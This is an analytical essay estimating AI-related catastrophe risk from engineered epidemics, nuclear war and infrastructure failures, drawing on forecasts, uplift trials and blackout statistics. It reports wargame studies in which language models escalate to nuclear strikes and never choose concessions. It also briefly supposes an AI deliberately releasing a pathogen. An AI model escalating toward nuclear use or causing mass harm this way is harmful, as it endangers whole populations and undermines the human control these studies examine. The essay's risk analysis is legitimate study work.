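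OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team on the virology test in April 2025, before the institute published the survey results. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore put the annual risk at 1.5%. But people who think a test is a decade away probably imagine that the AI that passes it will also be far more capable in other ways. If the test was easier than they thought, a pass is weaker evidence of danger, and some of them might have lowered the 1.5% on hearing the news.

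An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is a tenth the size of the smallest mid-sized disaster. If larger epidemics follow the exponent that Cirillo and Taleb found in the historical record (α ≈ 0.62), about a quarter of those that kill at least 100,000 people kill at least a million, and about 1 in 270 kill at least 830 million. A 1.5% annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths would then mean an 8% chance of one with at least a million deaths by 2050, and about a 0.13% chance of a global catastrophe.

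### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, made a more detailed estimate for individuals and very small groups. It starts with the number of people who could make a dangerous virus without being stopped. Righetti multiplies this by the share of them who would try in a given year, by the chance that a release "takes off" and kills at least 10,000 people, and by the average number of deaths if it does.

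| Righetti's central estimates | Baseline | AI coaching | AI coaching and new pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make and release a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that a release takes off | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

In the "AI coaching" column, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%, and helps them plan an attack. All these figures leave out the effect of any new safeguards.

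AI coaching adds 12,000 expected deaths a year and raises the annual chance of an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points, if we use Righetti's rounded figure of 1.0%. Dividing one by the other gives the average toll of an added epidemic:

12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

This is a mid-sized disaster. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Again dividing the increase in expected deaths by the increase in annual chance gives 1.2 million deaths per additional event.

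Righetti's own input for the average toll is higher, at 2.5 million. The gap is probably there because the model multiplies whole ranges of values and reports the median result. When a few outcomes are far worse than the rest, the median is lower than the product of the averages. The ranges are also very wide. For AI coaching, the 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15% to about 13%.

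An average of a million or two is also a poor guide to a typical epidemic because, as with wars, a few enormous events account for much of the expected harm. Righetti compared several sources and found that most gave an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Without the epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

How often those enormous epidemics happen depends on the assumed tail of the death toll distribution. Righetti gives a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for an epidemic that takes off. If a lognormal distribution fits that range, the chance of at least 830 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, is about 1 in a million. A power law that starts at 10,000 deaths, with the α of 0.71 that Marani and colleagues found for past epidemics, gives about 1 in 3,100. Even with the power law, a lone attacker coached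 by AI would kill that many people about once in 300,000 years.

The worst case is more worrying in the scenario with new pathogens. The annual chance of an epidemic is only about a quarter higher than with coaching alone, but expected deaths almost quadruple. The lower end of Righetti's range for deaths stays at 100,000, while the upper end rises from 10 million to 100 million. This makes the curve flatter and records of natural epidemics a poorer guide to it.

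### The exponent in the 2022 forecasts

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave the largest epidemics much higher probabilities than Righetti's model would suggest. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that engineered pathogens would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. Applying the power law above to Righetti's rate with AI coaching gives about 0.025% over the same period. Much of the difference could come from governments and larger groups, which the tournament's question included and Righetti left out.

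The tournament also asked about engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity. Superforecasters gave this a 4% chance and experts 10.25%. After conversion to expected numbers of events, superforecasters thought the 1% event about 5.1 times as frequent as the 10% event, and experts thought it about 3.6 times as frequent. Since the death toll differs by a factor of ten, the exponents are

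α = log₁₀(5.1) ≈ 0.71 for superforecasters

α = log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 0.55 for experts

These are close to the exponents for past epidemics. If the same lines continue down to a million deaths, both groups should expect about one engineered epidemic of at least that size by 2100, with a 1% to 2.5% chance that it becomes a global catastrophe.

The lines may not continue, however. Other questions from the tournament give exponents for smaller and larger events.

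| Death tolls compared | α, superforecasters | α, biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 100,000 (biological weapons, by 2050) | 0.51 | None: the median for 100,000 was zero |
| 1% and 10% of humanity (engineered pathogens) | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 10% of humanity and extinction (engineered pathogens) | 1.9 | 0.48 |

The superforecasters' curve bends down sharply near the top, as it would if survivors in remote places were very hard to reach. The experts thought that a third of the epidemics that kill a tenth of humanity would kill nearly everyone, so their curve stays almost straight. The two groups roughly agree about how a million deaths could become 830 million, and they disagree mainly about what happens after that.

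The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that biological weapons would cause no event with 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet they gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 80 million people by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or that they may have had other causes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. If the second explanation is right, some of the 3% belongs under loss of control.

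All these exponents are rough. The participants debated the 1% question for months, but they answered the 10% question in a separate survey. They gave no reasons in that survey because the organizers feared that written reasoning might contain dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. If their median had been 1.5% instead of 3%, α would be about 0.85 instead of 0.55. The forecasts also cover every engineered pathogen, whether or not AI was involved.

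### The ability to kill and the wish to kill

The case for a large increase in risk depends on who gains the ability to cause an epidemic. Amodei argues that the people able to release a plague are mostly not the people who would want to. Someone with the ability is probably highly educated, with a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but can't make a pathogen. If AI could guide that loner through the whole process, correcting mistakes over weeks or months, lack of skill would no longer prevent an attack.

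Amodei mentions three exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent mail bombs; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

Righetti assumes almost the opposite about motive. In the baseline, a person with a doctorate in laboratory biology is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as a science graduate, and thirty times as likely as someone with neither qualification. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought biologists would be more aware of the option, and people are more likely to attempt something if they expect to succeed. Because of this assumption, AI coaching increases the number of capable people elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold. If all 981,000 capable people were as likely to try as the biologists, the annual chance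 of an epidemic would be about 6% instead of 1%. If Amodei is right that unskilled people are more likely to want mass death, even 6% may be too low.

Nobody has good data on how often people attempt such attacks. Righetti's 90% range for biologists is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people per year, and Righetti expects motive to be harder to estimate than the other inputs. Public records miss plots that failed or that the police kept quiet. People may also become more interested in an attack if they hear that AI makes one feasible.

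Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. An epidemic may infect the attacker, it can't easily single out an enemy, and the work takes more patience than most violent people have. Righetti adds that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Several tournament participants doubted that a government would choose a weapon it could not aim. Amodei replies that some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, are very patient, and that even if the motive is extremely rare, one attacker who has it is enough. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks that with millions of people using AI over a few years, there is a serious risk of one that kills millions.

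"Only once" is a good argument for taking precautions, but it is incomplete as a forecast, because Righetti puts the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people at only one in five.

### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

People who doubt that AI would make attackers much more able point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Hands-on trials are the best way to test this, and the largest public one took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models, whose biological safety filters were turned off. The participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that simulated the work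 of making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling.

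Righetti's coaching scenario requires the success rate among science graduates to rise by ten percentage points. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks is a ratio of 1.32, which would raise the 6.6% success rate by about two points. The upper end of the estimate's range, 2.35, would raise it by about nine. The trial is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached Righetti's threshold.

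The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better. Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill were caused by the models, so a new trial could find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw a broader conclusion and warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as a defence. But reading old conversations can't show how many beginners would have succeeded with better advice.

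Computer-based tests give more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used AI for up to 13 hours beat experts on several tests. But they often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that beginners don't make full use of a model. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a review of how far such test scores fall short of estimating real danger. On present evidence they fall far short, because AI models were already beating most virologists on a written test in the same year that they made little difference to beginners in a laboratory.

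In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that AI could help people make destructive biological weapons but had not yet done so, according to Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He was concerned that fairly unsophisticated attackers could gain new abilities if governments failed to set effective limits. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found models better than before at answering biology questions but still struggling to complete a design task from start to finish.

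OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners. Specialized AI tools for biological research are much less protected. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the biology section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Researchers have already used such tools to design a virus, though one that infects only bacteria. Chatbot safeguards may keep beginners from making known pathogens, but they do little to stop an expert from using an open tool to design a worse one.

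## War and nuclear weapons with AI in the chain of decision

Samotsvety's forecasters thought war was the most likely cause of more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. Their summary gives the probability as 23%, although the five individual answers, which ranged from 20% to 40%, combine to 25%. For comparison, one forecaster noted that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people in two years.

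At least one of the forecasters expected AI to add a great deal to the risk. That forecaster put the chance of such a war at about 60% if superintelligence arrives within the decade, because it would be so destabilizing, and at about 25% if it doesn't. Under the but-for test, AI causes a war if the war would not have happened without it. These estimates suggest that AI would be responsible for 35 of the 60 percentage points, or about 58% of the wars in a world with superintelligence, even if historians could never say which ones.

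If these wars grow like past ones (α between about 0.53 and 0.67), a 25% chance of a million deaths implies a 0.3% to 0.8% chance of a global catastrophe in the decade. Samotsvety's forecasts of a third world war suggest that the probability falls more slowly as the death toll rises. The group put the chance of such a war at 12% in its summary and 15% in its detailed results, and two forecasters took "third world war" to mean at least ten million deaths. On that reading, α is about 0.25 to 0.3 between one million and ten million deaths.

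### How AI could start a war, widen it or make it deadlier

AI could make war more likely by making governments afraid of falling behind. A government that expects a rival's AI to produce a decisive military lead within a few years must choose between fighting now and negotiating later from weakness. The rival can promise not to exploit its lead, but nothing would force it to keep that promise later. Both sides therefore have a reason to build faster, and the weaker side has a reason to strike first. Several of Samotsvety's forecasters attributed much of their estimated risk of war to a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

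AI could also make a crisis escalate faster. Suppose sensors report incoming missiles, an AI system summarizes the evidence and ranks the possible responses, and a leader has a few minutes to pick one. The leader is under the most pressure if the country plans to launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles before the enemy's missiles land.

False alarms make nuclear warning systems dangerous. Luisa Rodriguez estimates the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. At that rate, if a warning system detected every real attack but also raised a false alarm once every ten years, about 96% of its alarms would be false, even if every exchange began with a surprise attack. AI would make such a system safer if it filtered out false alarms, but more dangerous if it left less time to check alarms or if officers trusted it too much.

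Faster escalation, unlike a higher number of wars, changes α. Suppose that a war that has reached any given death toll has a fixed probability p of going on to double it. Death tolls then follow a power law with

α = −log₂ p

With a power-law exponent α of 0.6, typical of past wars, a war that reaches a given death toll has a 66% chance, p, of going on to double it. Getting from a million deaths to 830 million takes nearly ten doublings, so small changes in p compound. If AI raised p to 75%, α would fall to about 0.42, and the chance that a million-death war becomes a global catastrophe would rise from 1.8% to 6.1%.

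AI could make fighting deadlier through autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Autonomous drones could keep a civil war growing after it would otherwise have run short of recruits, because the size of a drone force depends on how many drones factories can make.

Drones don't copy themselves as viruses do, so the deaths they cause grow only in proportion to their number. If one in ten kills one person, a million deaths would take ten million drones, and 830 million deaths would take 8.3 billion. Autonomous weapons are therefore a more plausible route to a mid-sized disaster than to a global catastrophe, unless their use leads to nuclear war.

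### Language models as leaders in a crisis

No government has yet gone through a nuclear crisis with AI advisers in a way that outsiders can study, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, ran every scenario ten times, and did not tell the models they were in a simulation.

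GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which for GPT-3.5 comes to about 1.2 attacks per simulation. The figure was 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All five models also built up their armed forces in every scenario, even though disarmament was an option.

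Simple instructions can reduce this behaviour. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the scenario with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. When they added fewer than 50 words that made the model consider de-escalation before it acted, the average escalation score fell by 57%. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers lowered the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

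The risk of a catastrophe, though, depends less on the average score than on the rare nuclear attack. None of the ten simulations with the de-escalation prompt included a nuclear attack, but the true rate could still be as high as one in four.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

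In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on a battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, a far larger strike that could hit the enemy's cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war.

| Share of games in which the model went at least this far | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
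|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it ordered a conventional operation on turn 18 and a nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before time ran out. Payne concedes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

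#### Objections to reading the games as forecasts

Gemini chose one of the three all-out wars. Random accidents caused the other two, which account for all of GPT-5.2's 14% in the table. To simulate accidents, *AI Arms and Influence* randomly replaced 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions with actions that were one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that these accidents could only escalate a crisis, and that they happened 46 times in the 21 games.

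The 95% figure also depends on the length of the games. An average game had about 31 actions, counting both sides. If each action had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, 95% of games would include at least one strike. Nuclear weapons could therefore appear in nearly every game even though the models usually chose something else.

The models may escalate because of how the game is designed. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In two of them, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, where one side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and also let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't tell which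 difference from Payne's games mattered.

Even if they are right about goals, the result is not very reassuring, because real governments have goals and deadlines. An official who asks an AI system how to win a territorial dispute gives it a goal.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models are evidence only about models, while people would still make the decisions in a nuclear war. They also suggest that the models escalate because they learn from strategic writing that is full of threats and resolve but has little about how to accept defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. League and Dawson found a similar problem in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model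 that repeats patterns from the Cold War may likewise predict a new crisis poorly.

Rates of nuclear use were much lower in a larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with real nuclear-armed states in the leading role. They asked every question five times with the options in random order. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

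The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

These results may be closer to Payne's than they look, because a crisis involves many decisions. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%. A model with that chance of using nuclear weapons at each of 31 decisions would use them at least once in about 45% of crises. Claude never recommended nuclear use, so its figure would be zero. The comparison is rough, because Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, while a real crisis changes with each move.

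These experiments are evidence that a model's advice can change with its goal, with a deadline, or when it answers the same question again. An adviser like that could raise p, the chance that a conflict keeps growing. The experiments don't give a probability of nuclear war, because that depends on whether leaders follow the advice.

### From one bomb to a worldwide famine

A single nuclear explosion over a city could kill fewer or more than a million people. The Hiroshima bomb had killed roughly 140,000 people by the end of 1945. A much larger modern warhead over the centre of a crowded megacity might kill more than a million.

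A nuclear war would probably have to cause a famine to kill a tenth of humanity. Burning cities produce soot, and if the fires are intense enough, some of it rises too high for rain to wash out. It then spreads around the world and dims the sun for years. Crops fail and people starve in countries that took no part in the war.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Four of them show the range:

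| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

CBS News reported in *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* that, in the worst case, crops would provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. Even a 7% fall would be the largest since records began in 1961.

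Direct deaths stay below 830 million in every row, even in a war with thousands of weapons. Whether a nuclear war becomes a global catastrophe therefore depends on how many people die in the famine, which is the most disputed part of the estimate.

The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would get there to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the simulated city had far too little material to burn. The amount of soot also depends on targets, since missiles aimed at remote silos would start fewer city fires. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food, and the toll would be lower if trade continued. Xia and colleagues considered some ways to adapt, but found that measures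 such as wasting less food would make little difference.

This disagreement has a large effect on the probability of a global catastrophe. Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38% a year gives a 3.7% chance of a US–Russia exchange within ten years. If every exchange were as bad as the one in the last row of the table, the chance of a global catastrophe would also be 3.7%. If only the 11% of exchanges that Rodriguez expected to cause a severe nuclear winter killed a tenth of humanity, it would be 0.4%. If AI made an exchange 50% more likely, it would add between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about smoke and food rather than AI.

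### Where a nuclear war would stop

The table has no obvious gap in death tolls. A war between India and Pakistan with 100 small nuclear weapons falls short of a global catastrophe, and one with 250 is probably large enough to count. If leaders used a few weapons at a time and could stop at any point, the death tolls of nuclear wars would vary widely, and a smooth curve might describe them well.

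However, leaders may not be able to stop a nuclear war whenever they choose. Each side has a reason to fire many of its missiles early, because it could lose them if it waits. An attack on command posts might also leave nobody with the authority to end the war. If stopping is this difficult, most nuclear wars would either end after a few explosions or continue until both sides had used much of their arsenals.

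Payne's games contain some evidence for each pattern. Tactical nuclear use was almost universal, but a model chose all-out war only once, as if that were a separate line most would not cross. Under a deadline, however, GPT-5.2 went from conventional fighting to a nuclear campaign in one turn. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there is no record of human decisions to compare with these results.

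Even on the lower estimate, nuclear wars don't fit the curve for past wars. If nearly every US–Russia exchange kills at least a million people and 11% kill at least 830 million, α is about 0.33 between those sizes. If every exchange causes a worldwide famine, α is close to zero. Both values are lower than the exponents for past wars. Only one of those wars involved nuclear weapons, and they caused a small share of its deaths.

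These wars are therefore better described by a mixture, in which AI-related wars without nuclear weapons can follow the historical curve and nuclear wars need a separate estimate. This partly reproduces the pattern people expect from an AI takeover, with catastrophes more common than the smaller disasters would suggest, even though no AI system has escaped control in these wars.

### Rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

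Governments have made little progress on binding rules for autonomous weapons. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Countries agreed only to further discussions, aiming to develop new rules within two years. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

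Armed forces have begun testing AI without waiting for rules on its use. Rivera and colleagues note that in 2023 the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning, and that companies including Palantir and Scale AI were working on decision systems for the US government.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would mainly address how deadly the fighting is. It would do little about AI systems that advise a leader during a crisis, because a person would still choose the target.

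Promises about nuclear launch have a similar gap. Jensen and colleagues note that all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the benchmark, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike most often when advising North Korea, in 31% of answers, compared with 10% for the United States.

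A promise of human control doesn't limit how much an AI adviser may influence decisions. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials could come to rely on AI advice so heavily that they approve it with little thought, which would leave the system effectively in charge. Other countries would struggle to detect this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

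Giving leaders more time would be easier to verify, at least in part, and would help even if nobody could predict how the models behave. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* recommends that governments move away from launch on warning, at least in peacetime. A leader who doesn't have to respond to a warning within minutes can wait to see if any missiles land, regardless of whether the warning came from an AI system or a faulty radar.

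## Failures and attacks that spread through infrastructure

Power grids, water systems, hospitals, payment networks and food supply depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often named infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as the source of a first major AI disaster. Large blackouts happen every few years, so researchers can measure what they cost and how many people they kill.

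### How a blackout spreads

A power grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second. When a transmission line fails, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. If this overloads another line, automatic equipment disconnects that line and the load shifts again, in what engineers call a cascading failure.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the blackout began in Ohio. The local utility's computers were failing that afternoon, and power lines touched trees it had not trimmed. At first the grid readjusted after each loss. Then protective devices began reacting to heavy loads as if they were faults, and cut off lines too quickly for operators to respond. The final collapse took less than three minutes and blacked out an area with 50 million people. The task force thought that without these devices,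 operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to disconnect some customers and keep the power on for the rest.

An AI controller could make such a decision in seconds, which is a good reason to use one. But if the decision were wrong, people would have no time to correct it.

Failures also spread between networks. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, gas wells froze and power plants ran short of fuel. Grid operators then cut off customers to match the lower supply, including some gas facilities that fed the power plants. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry, found that operators at one point had nine minutes to prevent a further loss of generators that could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Broken pipes and low water pressure led to orders for more than 14 million people to boil their water. The city of Denton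 lost its gas supply and cut power to nursing homes and water pumps.

Most of the deaths come from these secondary failures. The 2003 blackout in New York stopped lifts, refrigerators and the pumps that supply water to buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. In Texas, dialysis patients found their clinics closed. People also die from the substitutes they use for grid power. Carbon monoxide from generators and heaters, and fires from candles and improvised cooking, caused four of the eight reported deaths in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

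### One model in many places

A cascade spreads through the connections between parts of a network, and it can stop where those connections end. Copies of the same AI model can fail together without being connected, because they have the same defect. Trout and colleagues found that three companies supply the models used in most business deployments.

Suppose 100 grid operators each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in that year is about 1 in 13 million. If they all rely on the same AI model, and fail only when a defect disables every copy, which has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance is 1 in 100. Both cases average one failure a year, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss the much higher risk of many operators failing at once.

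Real systems fall between these extremes. Operators can install updates at different times, keep manual controls, and limit what a model may do. But a large shared failure has already happened without AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. People had to repair many of the machines by hand.

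### What five events cost in money and lives

Official death tolls from blackouts are usually too low, because a death certificate may list heart disease without mentioning that the heating was off. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths beyond what is normal for that time of year.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, puts the overall increase in deaths at 28% and suggests causes including slower ambulances, closed pharmacies, and the strain on frail people of climbing stairs.

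Texas had counted 151 deaths when BuzzFeed News estimated that the true toll for the worst week was about 700, with a range of 426 to 978. Neighbouring states that had the same storm but no widespread blackouts saw no similar rise in deaths, which is good evidence that the loss of power caused much of the rise in Texas. The state's final count was 246. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that nearly two-thirds of those people died of hypothermia.

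The 2025 Iberian blackout lasted about ten hours in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* had earlier found a similar rise in Spain. It put expected deaths at about 1,160 a day, so 167 excess deaths over three days would be an increase of roughly 5%. Konstantinoudis and Riou give 2.4%, which would require twice as many expected deaths. The grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the day after the blackout, and a government report later blamed a technical fault (*Blackout in Spain*).

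The fifth event was NotPetya, a cyberattack in which destructive software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. The US and British governments attributed it to Russia's military. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion.

| Event | Estimated loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | $4–10 billion in the US | About 90 excess deaths in New York City alone |
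| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | None confirmed |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | $80–130 billion in Texas | 246 official, about 700 excess |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | None confirmed |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About €1.6 billion in Spain | 8 reported, about 167 excess in Spain |

*The CrowdStrike loss is an estimate by the insurer Parametrix, and the Iberian loss is from the Spanish employers' federation.*

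Although no deaths have been confirmed, both software failures disrupted hospitals and may have caused some. A small rise in deaths spread over many countries would be very hard to detect.

The ratio of financial losses to deaths varies widely across these events. The loss per excess death was about €10 million in Spain and between $110 million and $190 million in Texas. NotPetya cost about as much as the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout but has no confirmed deaths.

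A threshold of "deaths or dollars" therefore combines two curves, one for deaths and one for financial damage. The Texas freeze may have done enough financial damage to count as "catastrophic" in Saeri and colleagues' study, but it would have had to kill about 1,400 times as many people to qualify by deaths alone.

Financial losses can also grow large while few people die. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. The distribution of financial losses could therefore have a very heavy tail even if that of deaths did not.

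### The heavy tail in blackout sizes

Large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of records. They found that the number of customers who lost power had a tail exponent α of 0.82 for North America as a whole, 0.84 for its eastern grid and 0.92 for its western grid. At these exponents, about one in seven or eight blackouts in the tail is at least ten times the size of the smallest.

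Other studies found roughly similar values. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found an α of 1 for the amount of power lost in North American blackouts. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists density exponents of about 1.3 to 2.0 from several countries, which correspond to an α of about 0.3 to 1.

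Carreras and colleagues point out that the cost of a blackout rises at least in proportion to its size. The probability of a blackout falls slowly enough with size that large blackouts can account for more of the total expected cost than medium ones.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the heavy tail. One explanation is that grids tend to operate near their limits. Companies add capacity after a blackout, but demand grows until the spare capacity is gone and a small fault can again spread a long way. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offer a simpler explanation. When a grid breaks into pieces, the size of the shortage depends mainly on the size of the largest city in the affected piece, and city sizes follow a power law. In their simulations of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts involved only one such break, rather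 than a long series of small failures.

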